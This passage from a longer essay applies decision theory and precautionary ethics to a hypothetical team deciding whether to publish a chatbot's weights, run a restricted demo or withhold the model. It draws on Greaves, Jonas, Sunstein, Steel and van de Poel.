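People who reject consequentialism have the same problem, because any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. Hilary Greaves makes this point in *Cluelessness* (2016), then examines two reasons for thinking that unknown effects don't matter. One is that effects fade with time. But helping an old woman across the road delays her and the helper by a few seconds, which slightly changes when other people travel and whom they meet. Eventually a couple conceives a different child. Everything that child does is then an effect of the help, and the number of people affected grows with each generation.

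The other reason is that the effects cancel out on average. If each later effect adds or subtracts one unit of value, with equal chances and independently of the rest, the total averages zero across many possible histories, but any single history will probably end some way from zero. The typical distance grows with the square root of the number of effects, from about 8 units after 100 effects to about 80 after 10,000. So the unknown effects will very probably outweigh the good of helping one person across a road. Greaves accepts that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will actually turn out better than another.

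(Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, questions an assumption behind the whole debate. On one reading, talk of "the consequences" of an act makes no sense, and on another it presupposes something startling about what would have happened otherwise.)

Greaves's solution is to judge acts by their expected value, which we calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Helping the old woman and not helping her might each lead to the birth of a dictator, and nothing suggests that either is more likely to. The possibility therefore changes the expected value of both acts by the same amount and cancels out when we compare them, even though the actual effects may not.

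Lenman had already objected that this relies on the principle of indifference, which tells us to give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can give contradictory answers, depending on how we divide up the possibilities. If you know only that I'm about to take a book from my shelf, the chance of a red cover seems to be one half if the possibilities are red and not red, but one fifth if they are red, blue, green, yellow and other. Greaves agrees that the principle can't hold without restrictions, but thinks giving it up altogether would be a mistake. Statisticians commonly rely on a version of it when they interpret medical trials. And in the case of the old woman, every story in which helping her produces a dictator has an exact counterpart in which not helping her does.

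Lenman may also be too pessimistic for a statistical reason. We can't trace one act's effects for centuries, but we may have evidence that acts of a certain kind tend to turn out well, and we can act on that. This helps the team a little, since it knows something about, for example, what tends to happen with products that can't be recalled once released. But such evidence goes back only as far as the records do, which is a few years for chatbots with millions of users.

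### When there are reasons on both sides

Greaves calls the cases so far "simple" cluelessness and thinks they are harmless. In "complex" cluelessness, we have some reasons to think one act's unforeseen effects will tend to be much better than another's, other reasons to think they will tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators recommend it based on how many deaths of children under five it prevents. But saving children's lives also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments on both sides about whether a larger population is good. Foreign-funded health services might also lead people to demand less of their own government. Together, these effects could easily be larger than the benefit to the children. The arguments on the two sides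 differ in content, unlike the mirror-image stories about the dictator, so being unable to weigh them doesn't justify treating them as equal.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (Yim, 2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. If Yim is right, even the simple cases are harder for the team to set aside. But the distinction still helps the team identify which worries it can investigate.

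Releasing a chatbot produces effects of both kinds. Someone who stays up ten minutes later to talk to it may set off a chain of events that leads to a different child being born, but so may someone who goes to bed earlier because it was never released. The team has no reason to expect either chain to be worse, so it can ignore both.

Researchers deciding whether to publish a companion chatbot's weights can't ignore the long-term effects they have specific reasons to expect. The chatbot might comfort isolated people, as chatbots did in some short experiments, or replace the friends they would otherwise have called, as Zhao and colleagues' results suggest. Publishing the weights would help academics find the model's faults, but it would also help swindlers retrain it. There is no agreed way to weigh these effects against each other, so the decision is a case of complex cluelessness.

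The demo's few hundred visitors are too few to change how a society makes friends, so the team can ignore most of its distant effects unless it inspires many imitators. The team is still responsible for dealing with harms it can foresee, such as those from bad medical advice, even though it cannot predict the distant future.

Complex cluelessness is very common. Greaves finds it in decisions about going to war, choosing a career and giving up caffeine. Most people make such decisions without being paralysed, and Greaves is unsure how deep the problem is. The team still has to choose, though it can reasonably feel uncomfortable about its choice.

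### Expected value

To compare ways of choosing, suppose the team imagines three futures and scores each option in each one. These scores are invented. They cover the good and harm to everyone affected, relative to withholding the model, which always scores zero.

| | Benign | Slow, diffuse harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Publish the weights** | 10 | −4 | −40 |
| **Restricted demo** | 6 | 1 | −8 |
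| **Withhold** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Which future occurs depends on facts the team doesn't yet know, such as whether the model will be easy to adapt for fraud. Releasing the weights is the best option if the future is benign, because researchers everywhere can use them, but the worst if it is severe, because the team can't recall them.

The philosopher Thomas Douglas applies expected value to dangerous research in a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's collection. In a simplified example, scientists are deciding whether to find out how to make a flu virus spread through the air. The project has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5% chance of leading to a terrorist attack that kills 100,000 people. On average it would save 2,500 lives and cause 5,000 deaths, so the scientists shouldn't go ahead. If the chance of an attack were 2%, the project would cause 2,000 deaths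 on average, and they should go ahead. It is hard to see what evidence a laboratory could use to tell whether the chance is 5% or 2%.

The same thing happens with the team's table. Here are the expected values of the three options for three sets of odds:

| Odds of benign, slow and severe | Weights | Demo | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 8%, 2% | 7.88 | 5.32 | 0 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 2.2 | 3.6 | 0 |
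| One third each | −11.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

In the first row, the figure for publishing the weights is 0.9 × 10 − 0.08 × 4 − 0.02 × 40 = 7.88. An optimistic team should publish the weights, a more worried one should run the demo, and one that thinks all three futures are equally likely should withhold the model. All three teams agree about how good or bad each outcome would be.

The team can still learn something without settling on exact odds. Compared with the demo, the weights gain 4 points in the benign future, lose 5 in the slow one and lose 32 in the severe one. Because the three probabilities must add up to 1, the weights have the higher expected value only when

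9 × P(slow harm) + 36 × P(severe harm) < 4.

If the chance of slow harm is 8%, the weights stop being the better choice once the chance of severe harm passes about 9%. So the team only has to decide whether that chance could be as high as 9%, which is easier than deciding whether it is 2% or 3%, though people may still disagree about it.

The case for expected value is that it weighs every outcome, good or bad, by how likely it is. People who take many small, independent gambles usually do well by following it. But the team is making one large gamble, and other people will bear most of the losses.

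Thomas Douglas considers several further objections. We may have no single scale for comparing a scientific advance with a death, and people who estimate probabilities have biases. The rule also leaves out how widely the outcomes vary and whether researchers cause a harm themselves or somebody else misuses their work. Under the rule, a finding with equal chances of scoring 100 and −100 is no worse than a certain zero, although a cautious person might well prefer the zero. In real cases, withholding has uncertain results too, because another laboratory may produce the same thing, so the row of zeros in the team's table is too simple.

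He leaves open whether all these objections succeed and suggests treating expected value as a starting point, so that anyone who departs from it has to give a reason. This seems about right for the team. To calculate expected value, the team has to state how likely and how bad it thinks each future is, and a colleague can then challenge those figures. But if the team invents a probability, it shouldn't treat the result as evidence.

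### Rules that don't need probabilities

A team that refuses to estimate any odds might treat the three futures as equally likely, as in the last row of the table, so as not to favour any of them. The odds then depend on how the team lists the futures, which is the same problem as with the red book. Suppose the team splits the benign future in two, according to whether researchers use the model mainly to study language or mainly to study safety, and gives both the same scores. Equal odds now make a benign outcome 50% likely. The demo's expected value rises from −0.3 to 1.25, so the team should run the demo rather than withhold the model, even though it has learned nothing new about the world. Smithson, whose chapter on unknowns is in the same collection, reports that people's own estimates are also biased towards giving every item on a list the same probability.

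Under the maximin rule, the team ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst scores are −40 for the weights, −8 for the demo and 0 for withholding, so the team should withhold. Some versions of the precautionary principle resemble this rule. Maximin makes sense when the worst outcome would be intolerable and people don't lose much by avoiding it.

Critics usually object that maximin ignores everything except the worst case. Under maximin, the team should withhold the demo even if it scored 6,000 instead of 6 in the benign future and severe harm were extremely unlikely. The rule is also less safe than it looks, because it depends on scoring the worst case correctly. Suppose that, if the team withholds its model, lonely people use a much worse chatbot from a less careful company, and the team scores this at −9. The demo now has the least bad worst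 outcome, so under maximin the team should choose it, although the rule had seemed to favour doing nothing.

Minimax regret is a compromise between these extremes. An option's regret in a future is how far its score falls below the best score available in that future. The rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret.

| | Benign | Slow, diffuse harm | Severe harm | Largest regret |
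|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Publish the weights** | 0 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| **Restricted demo** | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| **Withhold** | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

So the team should run the demo. The rule is appealing because it counts missed benefits as well as harms. If the model is harmless and useful, withholding it is also a mistake, which maximin does not count.

Its best-known defect is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the answer. Suppose the team could instead spend the year building a tool to detect fraud committed with chatbots. It would waste some effort in the benign future (−2), make no difference in the slow one (0) and do some good in the severe one (5). Because 5 is now the best score in the severe future, the demo's largest regret rises to 13. The new tool's is 12 and withholding's is still 10, so the team should now cancel the demo and withhold the model, which seems strange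 given that it won't build the tool either.

The demo also does well because it lies between two extremes, and Smithson shows why such an option is valuable. If we ignore the slow harm and suppose the team could only publish the weights or withhold them, publishing would gain it 10 or lose it 40, so it should publish if the benign future is more than four times as likely as the severe one. With the demo available, the team can set two standards. It should open the demo if the benign future is more than one and a third times as likely as the severe one, and publish the weights only if it is more than eight times as likely.

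Smithson compares the decision to a criminal trial in Scotland, where the "not proven" verdict gave juries an option between guilty and not guilty. When the only choices are to ban research or leave it alone, demanding very high odds of safety makes sense only if a ban would do very little harm compared with the misuse it prevents. Someone who thinks a ban would do a lot of harm but still wants to be careful needs a third choice.

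### Using more than one set of odds

The team can work with every set of odds that the evidence allows, instead of settling on one or using none. Philosophers call this using imprecise probabilities. For example, the team might say that the chance of severe harm is between 2% and 10%, rather than 2%.

Smithson suggests finding such a range by randomly dividing a group of experts in two. One half estimates the probability that anything bad will happen. The other half estimates a probability for each harm on a list, which ends with a space for everything else. The second group's probabilities will probably add up to more than the first group's single figure, because a list brings harms to mind. The two results can serve as rough lower and upper estimates. Someone who knows nothing at all can give a range from 0 to 100%, which doesn't change when the team makes the list longer. However, people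 asked for ranges still tend to centre them on an equal share for each item, so using ranges doesn't remove the bias by itself.

Now suppose the team takes the first two rows of the expected-value table seriously and can't choose between them. The demo beats withholding under both sets of odds, so the team can rule out withholding. Between the weights and the demo, the two rows disagree. Greaves discusses several ways to proceed:

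- **A permissive rule** allows any option unless some other option beats it under every set of odds. The team may publish the weights or run the demo.
- **A strict rule** allows an option only if no other beats it under any set of odds. The team may do nothing on the list, including nothing.
- **A third rule** leaves it indeterminate whether the team may publish the weights, and likewise whether it may run the demo.

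Greaves thinks the third of these best explains why such decisions feel so uncomfortable, but the team can't use it to decide what to do. A cautious rule, which Greaves mentions only in passing, is to choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The lowest values are 2.2 for the weights, 3.6 for the demo and 0 for withholding, so the team should run the demo.

It is hard to decide which sets of odds to include. If the team adds equal odds, the permissive rule no longer excludes any option, and the cautious rule now favours withholding by a third of a point. A narrow range may reflect false confidence, while a range that is too wide may not help the team decide. Still, using a range lets the team see when a decision depends on a disagreement about probability. If releasing the weights is best at a 2% chance of harm and releasing the demo is best at 10%, two colleagues can argue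 about that difference instead of accusing each other of recklessness or timidity.

### Looking for an option that holds up

With most of these rules, one starts with a list of options and chooses the best. In robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, an American research organisation, one starts by asking how each option could fail. The method is meant to improve decisions rather than predictions. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) argues that pursuing predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous for problems such as climate change.

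Analysts using this method run a computer model many times with different assumptions and record how each strategy does in each run. They look for the few assumptions that separate the runs in which a strategy works from those in which it fails. Then they change the strategy to remove the weakness and run the model again. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes this process for flood walls, where a first round of analysis can suggest arrangements that nobody had considered.

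*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early use of the method in climate policy. Analysts compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and both together. They could not say exactly how the economy would respond, so they tested the policies against 1,611 combinations of assumptions and measured each policy's regret. Using both could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the technologies became more profitable at scale or people learned about them by using them. The analysts then calculated how likely certain conditions had to be for each policy to come out ahead. Using both came out ahead when serious climate damage and these departures from standard economics were each at least moderately likely, a result that a government could use without agreeing on a forecast.

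People who use the method often recommend "robust satisficing". Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, explain it as deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Suppose a result in the team's table is good enough if its regret is no more than 8. The demo meets that standard in all three futures, while the weights and withholding each meet it in two. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they find acceptable. In this example, the futures are the voters and the options are the candidates, so the demo wins with three votes.

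But if the team lowers the limit to 3, withholding passes in two futures and each of the other options passes in one, so withholding wins. Whoever sets the limit should do so before seeing which option it favours.

Counting futures also brings probabilities back in. Suppose the team uses the stricter limit and imagines 100 futures in detail, of which 90 happen to be benign, 8 involve slow harm and 2 severe harm. Releasing the weights now passes in 90 futures, withholding in 10 and the demo in 8. A team that chose to release the weights on this basis would in effect be assuming that a benign future was 90% likely. Mogensen and Thorstad raise this as a serious worry about robustness in general, but suggest it may have an answer. The team can partly avoid the problem by looking at why an option fails rather than how often.

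This is probably the most useful part of the method for a chatbot. The team has no simulation of how people make friends that is as trustworthy as a flood model. But it can ask what would have to be true for the demo to go badly, and then change the demo. If the danger is that some visitors will come to depend on the chatbot, the team could limit conversations per week. This might lower the benign score from 6 to 5 and raise the severe one from −8 to −3. The largest regret would then fall from 8 to 5, which is lower than for any option in the original table.

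### The future nobody listed

The three futures almost certainly don't cover everything that could happen, though every calculation so far assumes they do. A refrigerator company drawing up a table for CFCs in 1950 would have had no column for the ozone hole, and no choice of probabilities for the other columns would have made up for that omission.

A team can add a column called "something else" for possibilities it hasn't listed, but people tend to give such categories too little weight. In a classic experiment described by Smithson, people judged causes of a car failing to start as more likely when the list named them than when it included them in a general category at the end. If a team gives "something else" a 1% chance, the low figure may only reflect its inability to think of other possibilities.

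The team also can't score a future it can't describe, but it can work out how bad that future would have to be to change the decision. Suppose it accepts the optimistic odds but reserves a 5% chance for something unlisted and scales the other odds down to fit. The listed futures then contribute 7.49 to the expected value of the weights and 5.05 to that of the demo. To reverse that ranking, the unlisted future would have to be about 49 points worse for the weights than for the demo. In the severe future on the list, the difference is 32. So to choose the weights, the team would need to be fairly sure that it had missed nothing much worse than the harms it listed.

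Even if unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, the team has a reason to keep its options open. It can respond to a good surprise after a demo by publishing the weights, but it can do little about a bad surprise once it has published them. This reason doesn't depend on any estimate of probability. It isn't decisive, because people go without the benefits in the meantime, and waiting is worth more if the team is likely to learn something.

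An option that holds up in every future the team has imagined might also hold up in the ones it hasn't. Mogensen and Thorstad mention this argument but aren't sure they endorse it. Its strength depends on why the option holds up. Having few users and an off switch gives a demo some protection against almost any harm, including one nobody has thought of, while a very good filter for insults protects only against insults.

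The team can also decide in advance what would change its mind. Lempert's method borrows from an older kind of planning, in which people look for a plan's "load-bearing" assumptions, the ones that would make it fail if they were false. The demo's plan may assume that visitors come out of curiosity and soon leave. Many visitors returning every day would be a sign that this is wrong. The team could agree that if more than one visitor in twenty returns daily for two weeks, it will close the demo until it has asked them why. It should write this threshold down before the demo opens, because afterwards it will be easy to explain away a high number, especially if the visitors seem pleased.

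Other signs won't appear in the team's own data. A longer experiment might find that people who talk to chatbots for a year see less of their friends, or a rival might release a similar model, which would change what the team achieves by withholding its own. Somebody on the team has to watch for these signs and have the authority to reopen the decision. Every few months, the team should review its table with an outsider to see whether it needs another column.

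## Does precaution require holding a system back?

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that grim forecasts should count for more than hopeful ones, even before anyone assigns them probabilities or scores. Most rules for choosing under uncertainty treat the two alike until then.

### Giving warnings more weight

Jonas set out the first half of the argument in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972). For most of history, people's actions mainly affected those around them in the near future. Nobody blamed a person for the distant effects of a well-meant and well-considered act, which was fair because people had little power over the distant future. The effects of modern technology spread widely, add to one another and are often irreversible, so later generations act in circumstances that the first inventors never faced, and past experience is a poor guide. Jonas concluded that people now have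 a duty to know as much as their power requires. They can't fully meet this duty, because the ability to predict lags behind the ability to build, so they must at least recognise their ignorance and take it into account.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, Hans Jonas proposed a "heuristics of fear". Bertrand (2019) explains in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* that, on this view, people should listen to those who warn of catastrophe when forecasts conflict. The exercise in which a research team imagines its work as a dystopian story applies the same idea on a small scale.

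Jonas was concerned with "the permanence of genuine human life", as Bertrand quotes him, and one research chatbot doesn't threaten that. Someone could argue that a society whose members no longer confide in one another has lost something genuinely human, but they would have to explain why this is worse than an ordinary change of habits. So Jonas's argument gives a chatbot team much weaker guidance than it would give the builders of a nuclear weapon.

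Critics also object that systematically giving more weight to bad news leads to false beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes one reply, which is to separate what people believe from what they do. Scientists are usually stricter about false alarms than about missed effects, because false findings pile up and mislead later research. A regulator may reasonably prefer false alarms to missed harms, just as many people would rather have a virus scanner that blocks a harmless program than one that misses a virus. Suppose a trial gives a weak sign that heavy users of a chatbot phone their friends less. A journal might be right to reject this as a finding, but the team could still limit daily use while it investigates. The team should report the evidence as weak whether or not it limits use.

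Jonas also defended people whose warnings don't come true. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes his remark that a "prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", so it would be unjust to mock the prophet afterwards. This is a good defence if people prevented the harm by acting on the warning, but it can also excuse warnings that were simply mistaken. If the feared flood of AI propaganda failed to appear in 2024 because the cost of writing had never been the main obstacle, the warnings didn't prevent it. A team can avoid this confusion by writing down in advance what it would count as a false alarm.

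### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action before anyone has proved a serious harm. Under a weak form, lack of proof is no reason to delay protection. Governments adopted such a form in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which covers threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage and calls only for cost-effective measures. A team that accepts the weak form can't dismiss the worry about loneliness for lack of proof, but it still has to decide what to do about it.

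In the strong form, the innovator must show that the activity is safe. A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 declared that the burden of proof should fall on an activity's proponents rather than on the public. There are many positions between the two forms. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, reproduces four versions that the lawyer Richard Stewart distinguished. Applied to the conversational model, they would come to roughly this:

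- **Non-preclusion:** the team may not reject a safeguard just because the harm is uncertain.
- **Margin of safety:** if people who chat for two hours a day run into trouble, the team sets the limit well below two hours.
- **Best available technology:** the team uses the best safeguards that exist, unless it can show that there is no appreciable risk.
- **Prohibition:** the team doesn't release the model at all, unless it can show that there is no appreciable risk.

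Only the prohibitory version of precaution requires holding the system back. Its defenders needn't demand certainty, since they can set a threshold of evidence for the innovator to reach. This works for harms a team can test for, such as insults and bad medical advice, but it works badly for effects that take ten years to appear, because no test before release could supply the evidence. For those effects, a high threshold would amount to a permanent ban, and a low one would be a formality.

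The best argument for the strong form is that moving the burden of proof makes firms research the risks of their products before harm occurs (Sachs, *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*). If a product counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise, a company has a reason not to look for risks. If OpenAI had needed to show that its April 2025 update was not sycophantic, it would have had to build a test for sycophancy before the release.

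### Withholding also has victims

Sunstein accepts the weak form as a truism, but one that is still useful against people who demand certainty. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we were sure it was a problem. He objects to the strong form, which he reads as requiring regulation whenever there is a scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. Because regulation creates risks too, the strong form, taken seriously, rules out allowing an activity, forbidding it and anything in between.

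A companion chatbot for lonely people is a good test of this objection. Experiments on chatbots and loneliness have had mixed results, so the companion could plausibly comfort some people and isolate others. Under the strong form of precaution, a company is not allowed to release it, because some users might drift away from their friends, or to withhold it, because people it would have comforted will go without. Limiting use to half an hour a day doesn't solve the problem, since it leaves some risk of isolation and will sometimes cut a person off at a bad moment.

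According to Sunstein, the strong form seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and ignore the rest. For example, people dislike losses more than they like equal gains. Somebody may notice when a friendship fades because of a chatbot, but comfort that a person never received is easy to overlook. People also tend to assume that nature is safe and technology dangerous. Assuming that human company is safe could similarly make chatbots look worse than they are, because friends also give bad medical advice and tell people what they want to hear.

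Defenders of precaution reply that hardly anyone holds the principle Sunstein attacks. Most versions cover only serious harms, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in well-known past cases the risks of acting and of not acting were far from equal. That is true of asbestos but less clearly true of companion chatbots, whose measured effects on loneliness have so far been small in both directions. Requiring a minimum level of evidence before the principle applies doesn't answer Sunstein's objection either, as Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, because the evidence that the precaution itself causes harm may also reach that level.

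Another reply is that harming people is worse than failing to help them, so the people a chatbot isolates have a stronger complaint than those it would have comforted had it been released. Steel rejects this as a defence of regulation, because a government that bans something is acting, and so causes the harms of the ban. This seems right about governments, but a research team that never opens its demo isn't banning anything. It fails to help some lonely people, as does anyone else who doesn't offer them a chatbot. Once people depend on the demo, closing it is an act that may hurt them. The team is therefore freer to withhold the demo before launch than to close it afterwards.

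### When to guard against the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tries to rescue the principle by limiting it to cases in which guarding against the worst outcome is clearly reasonable. The underlying rule is maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes. Gardiner (2010), in *Ethics and climate change*, takes three conditions for using it from the political philosopher John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes a fourth from an earlier paper of Gardiner's:

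1. The people deciding have no reliable information about probabilities.
2. They care little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the precaution guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. Those outcomes are realistic.

Buying insurance is an everyday example. Sunstein objected that a rule with such conditions covers only trivial cases, because real precautions usually cost a lot. Gardiner replied that the cost in money isn't what matters. Suppose people could avoid catastrophic climate change, and keep a decent life for everyone, by waiting two more years for some luxury goods. They might care little about the delay even if the goods were worth an enormous sum.

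For the team that wants to publish its model's weights, the first condition holds for long-term effects. The fourth holds for fraud, but hardly for a general decline in friendship caused by one research model. The third is doubtful, because a chatbot with a few billion parameters could help swindlers and give people bad advice, which is serious but much less so than the catastrophes Gardiner has in mind. There would be a stronger case that a model met the third condition if it gave people substantial new help with building weapons.

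Whether the second condition holds depends on the alternative to open publication. If academics can get the weights by applying for them, open publication mainly benefits people who would have been refused or would never have applied. The team may care little about that gain, though a researcher without a university post may care a great deal. The precaution must also guarantee the minimum. If a similar model is already freely available, withholding this one guarantees very little.

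The demo meets a different set of the conditions. Its benefits are modest, so the team might not mind losing them. A visitor could realistically die after following the chatbot's advice, and that outcome is certainly unacceptable. But the team can test how often the model gives such advice, so it isn't entirely ignorant of the odds, and it can reduce the danger without closing the demo. Neither case clearly satisfies all four conditions, though releasing the weights of a more dangerous model easily could.

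Steel makes roughly this complaint. When all the conditions hold, the decision is easy and several competing rules give the same answer, but Gardiner's rule gives little guidance when they hold only in part, as they do for the team. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and denies that the rule captures our intuitions about precaution even in the central cases. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation do better, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong.

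### Consistency and proportion

Steel keeps the weak form as a general constraint that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. People then write a rule for the case at hand that names a harm, a level of evidence, and a precaution to take if the evidence for the harm reaches that level. Steel requires the precaution to be proportionate, meaning both consistent and efficient. It is consistent if the same rule does not also recommend against it, and efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent precautions.

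Suppose the makers of the companion chatbot adopt the rule "if an option could plausibly leave some people lonelier, avoid it". Releasing the chatbot and withholding it could each leave some people lonelier, so the rule rules out both options and they must change it. They could demand better evidence, such as a randomised trial, but there are currently trials on both sides, so this might not be enough. They could also define the harm more narrowly, for example as a serious worsening of loneliness in people who use the chatbot for several hours a day. The precaution could then be a daily limit, which would preserve most of the comfort the chatbot gives.

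For the weights, the team might adopt this rule: "if a release could plausibly cause serious harm that nobody could stop after noticing it, use a form of release that can be stopped". The rule counts against open weights but not against a demo or withholding the model, since the team can reverse both. Withholding everything has greater downsides than running a demo and sharing the weights with researchers who apply, so for efficiency the team should run the demo and share the weights this way if it has the staff to handle the applications. Someone might answer that keeping the weights back could also cause irreversible harm, because outsiders would find the model's faults too late. If that is plausible, the team has to check whether access by application would let them find the faults in time. The team also can't recall a copy that an approved researcher leaks.

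The team could adopt a rule that if tests of the demo turn up dangerous replies to people in crisis, it will block such replies and show a helpline number. Some visitors may feel rejected when this happens, so the team should test the safeguard too. Blocking these replies still gives up much less than closing the demo would.

A team could keep adjusting its rule until it gets the answer it wanted. The order of the steps gives some protection against this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel would have people choose a safety target first, then set the evidence requirement as low as they can without making the rule inconsistent. But if the team alone chooses the target, it can choose one that its model already meets.

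### Preparing for surprises

All these rules address only harms that somebody has thought of. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) argues that regulators can miss what actually happens whether they rely on proven risks or on worrying scenarios. Vivid scenarios can distract people from more likely problems. In nanotechnology, the idea that tiny self-copying robots might consume the planet received much attention, although the engineer who proposed it later said that other concerns deserved more.

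The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that people can build resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers after they appear and to learn from them, instead of trying to predict and prevent every danger. In van de Poel's summary, attempts to prevent risks often reduce the ability to deal with surprises. A small team, for example, could easily spend its whole budget on a filter for insults and have nobody left to read complaints, where an unexpected harm would probably show up first.

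For Dinan and colleagues, safety is also a form of resilience, so they don't try to settle once and for all which replies are safe. Ideas of safe language differ between cultures and change over time. The researchers compare their tests to unit tests, which are quick checks for particular errors early in software development. On this view, the tests are meant to be repeated, and a team that tests its model thoroughly before release still needs to test it afterward.

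OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update within days, which shows what resilience can achieve. But the flattery was easy to see, millions of people saw it at the same time, and OpenAI controlled the only copy. If the company had published the weights, people could have kept using the flattering version indefinitely.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI policy should centre on resilience. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions take a long time to adapt to new tools. Change that slow would leave time to notice problems and respond. They oppose policies that try to restrict powerful models to a few companies, because they think governments would struggle to enforce them and society would depend on those companies never failing. They see open models as a possible source of resilience, since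 many people can study them and build defences.

Their critics expect much faster change and think some failures could be too severe to recover from. *AI 2027* presents a scenario of this kind. For chatbots, the evidence on speed is mixed. ChatGPT reached 500 million weekly users in under two and a half years, much faster than most institutions adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that counting users exaggerates adoption, because many people use these tools only lightly. This is a fair point about economic effects, but it is less reassuring about dependence, which could do a lot of harm even if it affected only a small minority of heavy users.

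Whoever is right about the pace, relying on resilience means learning about a harm after somebody has suffered it, and the first to suffer are usually the first users. Van de Poel therefore favours introducing a technology gradually, subject to ethical conditions, while watching its effects and changing it.

### Designing for values that change

A team may also need to adapt because people's values have changed, even when nothing has gone wrong with the system. Van de Poel's 2018 paper on value change names adaptability, flexibility and robustness as technical features that help with this.

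Suppose most people in 2021 are happy for a companion chatbot to say it misses them, but by 2030 most consider this manipulative. If the chatbot is adaptable, its makers can retrain it to stop. If it is flexible, a school or a parent can turn off the affectionate style without waiting for a new model. A robust design remains acceptable across a range of values. For example, a chatbot that never stores conversations would still be acceptable after a large shift in opinion about privacy.

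Protecting users' privacy can conflict with detecting harm to them. A team that keeps no conversations loses the records that might show users becoming dependent. A reasonable compromise is to ask some users for permission to keep their conversations for a fixed period, and to delete everyone else's immediately. The users who agree may not be typical, so the team would still miss some problems.

Open weights are adaptable in that anyone can retrain the model to suit new values, including values that most of society rejects. With a hosted demo, the team can adapt the system for everyone, which gives the team a lot of power over what users get. People who distrust companies with that power have a serious reason to prefer open models, even if they accept that some harms would be harder to recover from.

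### Which harms allow recovery?

Resilience is a good policy if people notice a harm in time, can stop its cause, and can then recover. The harms of a conversational model differ greatly in these respects.

| Harm | Would people notice? | Could the team stop it? | Could those affected recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Insulting replies** | Quickly | In the demo, yes | Usually |
| **Dangerous advice in a crisis** | Sometimes too late | In the demo, for later users | Not from a death |
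| **Leaked conversations** | Often late | It can stop further leaks | Others may keep what has leaked |
| **Dependence on the chatbot** | Slowly | In the demo, by changing or closing it | Probably, in many cases |
| **A society that confides less** | Perhaps after many years | Not alone | Unknown |

Once the team publishes the model's weights, it cannot stop fatal advice, leaks or insulting replies in other people's copies. It should therefore take precautions before it gives up control of the model. Even if it keeps control, it should take precautions against fatal advice and leaks before release, but it can handle insulting replies largely by watching for them and correcting the model.

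Dependence is a harder case. The experiment in which people gave up AI for two weeks suggests that some effects on loneliness can reverse fairly quickly. But its participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and someone who has relied on a companion chatbot for five years may not recover so easily. If a whole society has come to depend on chatbots, a person who stops using one may find that their friends have not stopped. Jonas worried about this kind of cumulative change, in which people who want to correct a mistake no longer live in the conditions under which they made it. Neither precaution nor resilience deals well with it. A small team can at most avoid adding to it irreversibly and share what it learns with researchers who study whole populations.

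Even a demo becomes harder to withdraw when people grow attached to it, as participants did in the British trial of friendlier chatbots. A team can reduce this problem by announcing a closing date before anyone signs up, limiting how long each person can talk, and telling visitors where else they can find company. If visitors beg for an extension, the team should find out why before agreeing to one.

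## Is releasing a chatbot an experiment on its users?

Researchers testing a new drug on people must first satisfy an ethics committee, tell the volunteers what they are agreeing to, and stop if the drug does harm. A company that releases a new chatbot to the public faces few such requirements, although it may know less about the long-term effects. Van de Poel argues that releasing such a technology is also an experiment on people and should meet standards adapted from medical research.

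### Learning from use

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people haven't used it enough to judge its benefits and risks from experience. Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in computer display, was experimental when it was introduced, but a new bridge of a familiar design isn't. A technology can be experimental in some respects and familiar in others. Engineers have run nuclear power stations for more than fifty years, but nobody has yet stored the waste for the 10,000 years that may be necessary. Similarly, the makers of chatbots now know a lot about insulting replies but almost nothing about what happens to people who grow up with a chatbot at home.

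The argument is that even careful tests and forecasts cannot reveal all of an experimental technology's effects on society, because some appear only once people use it. Introducing the technology is therefore a social experiment, whether or not anyone calls it one. Van de Poel's answer to the Collingridge dilemma is to run this experiment deliberately rather than carelessly, by introducing the technology gradually. Because the experiment may hurt people, it must also meet ethical conditions.

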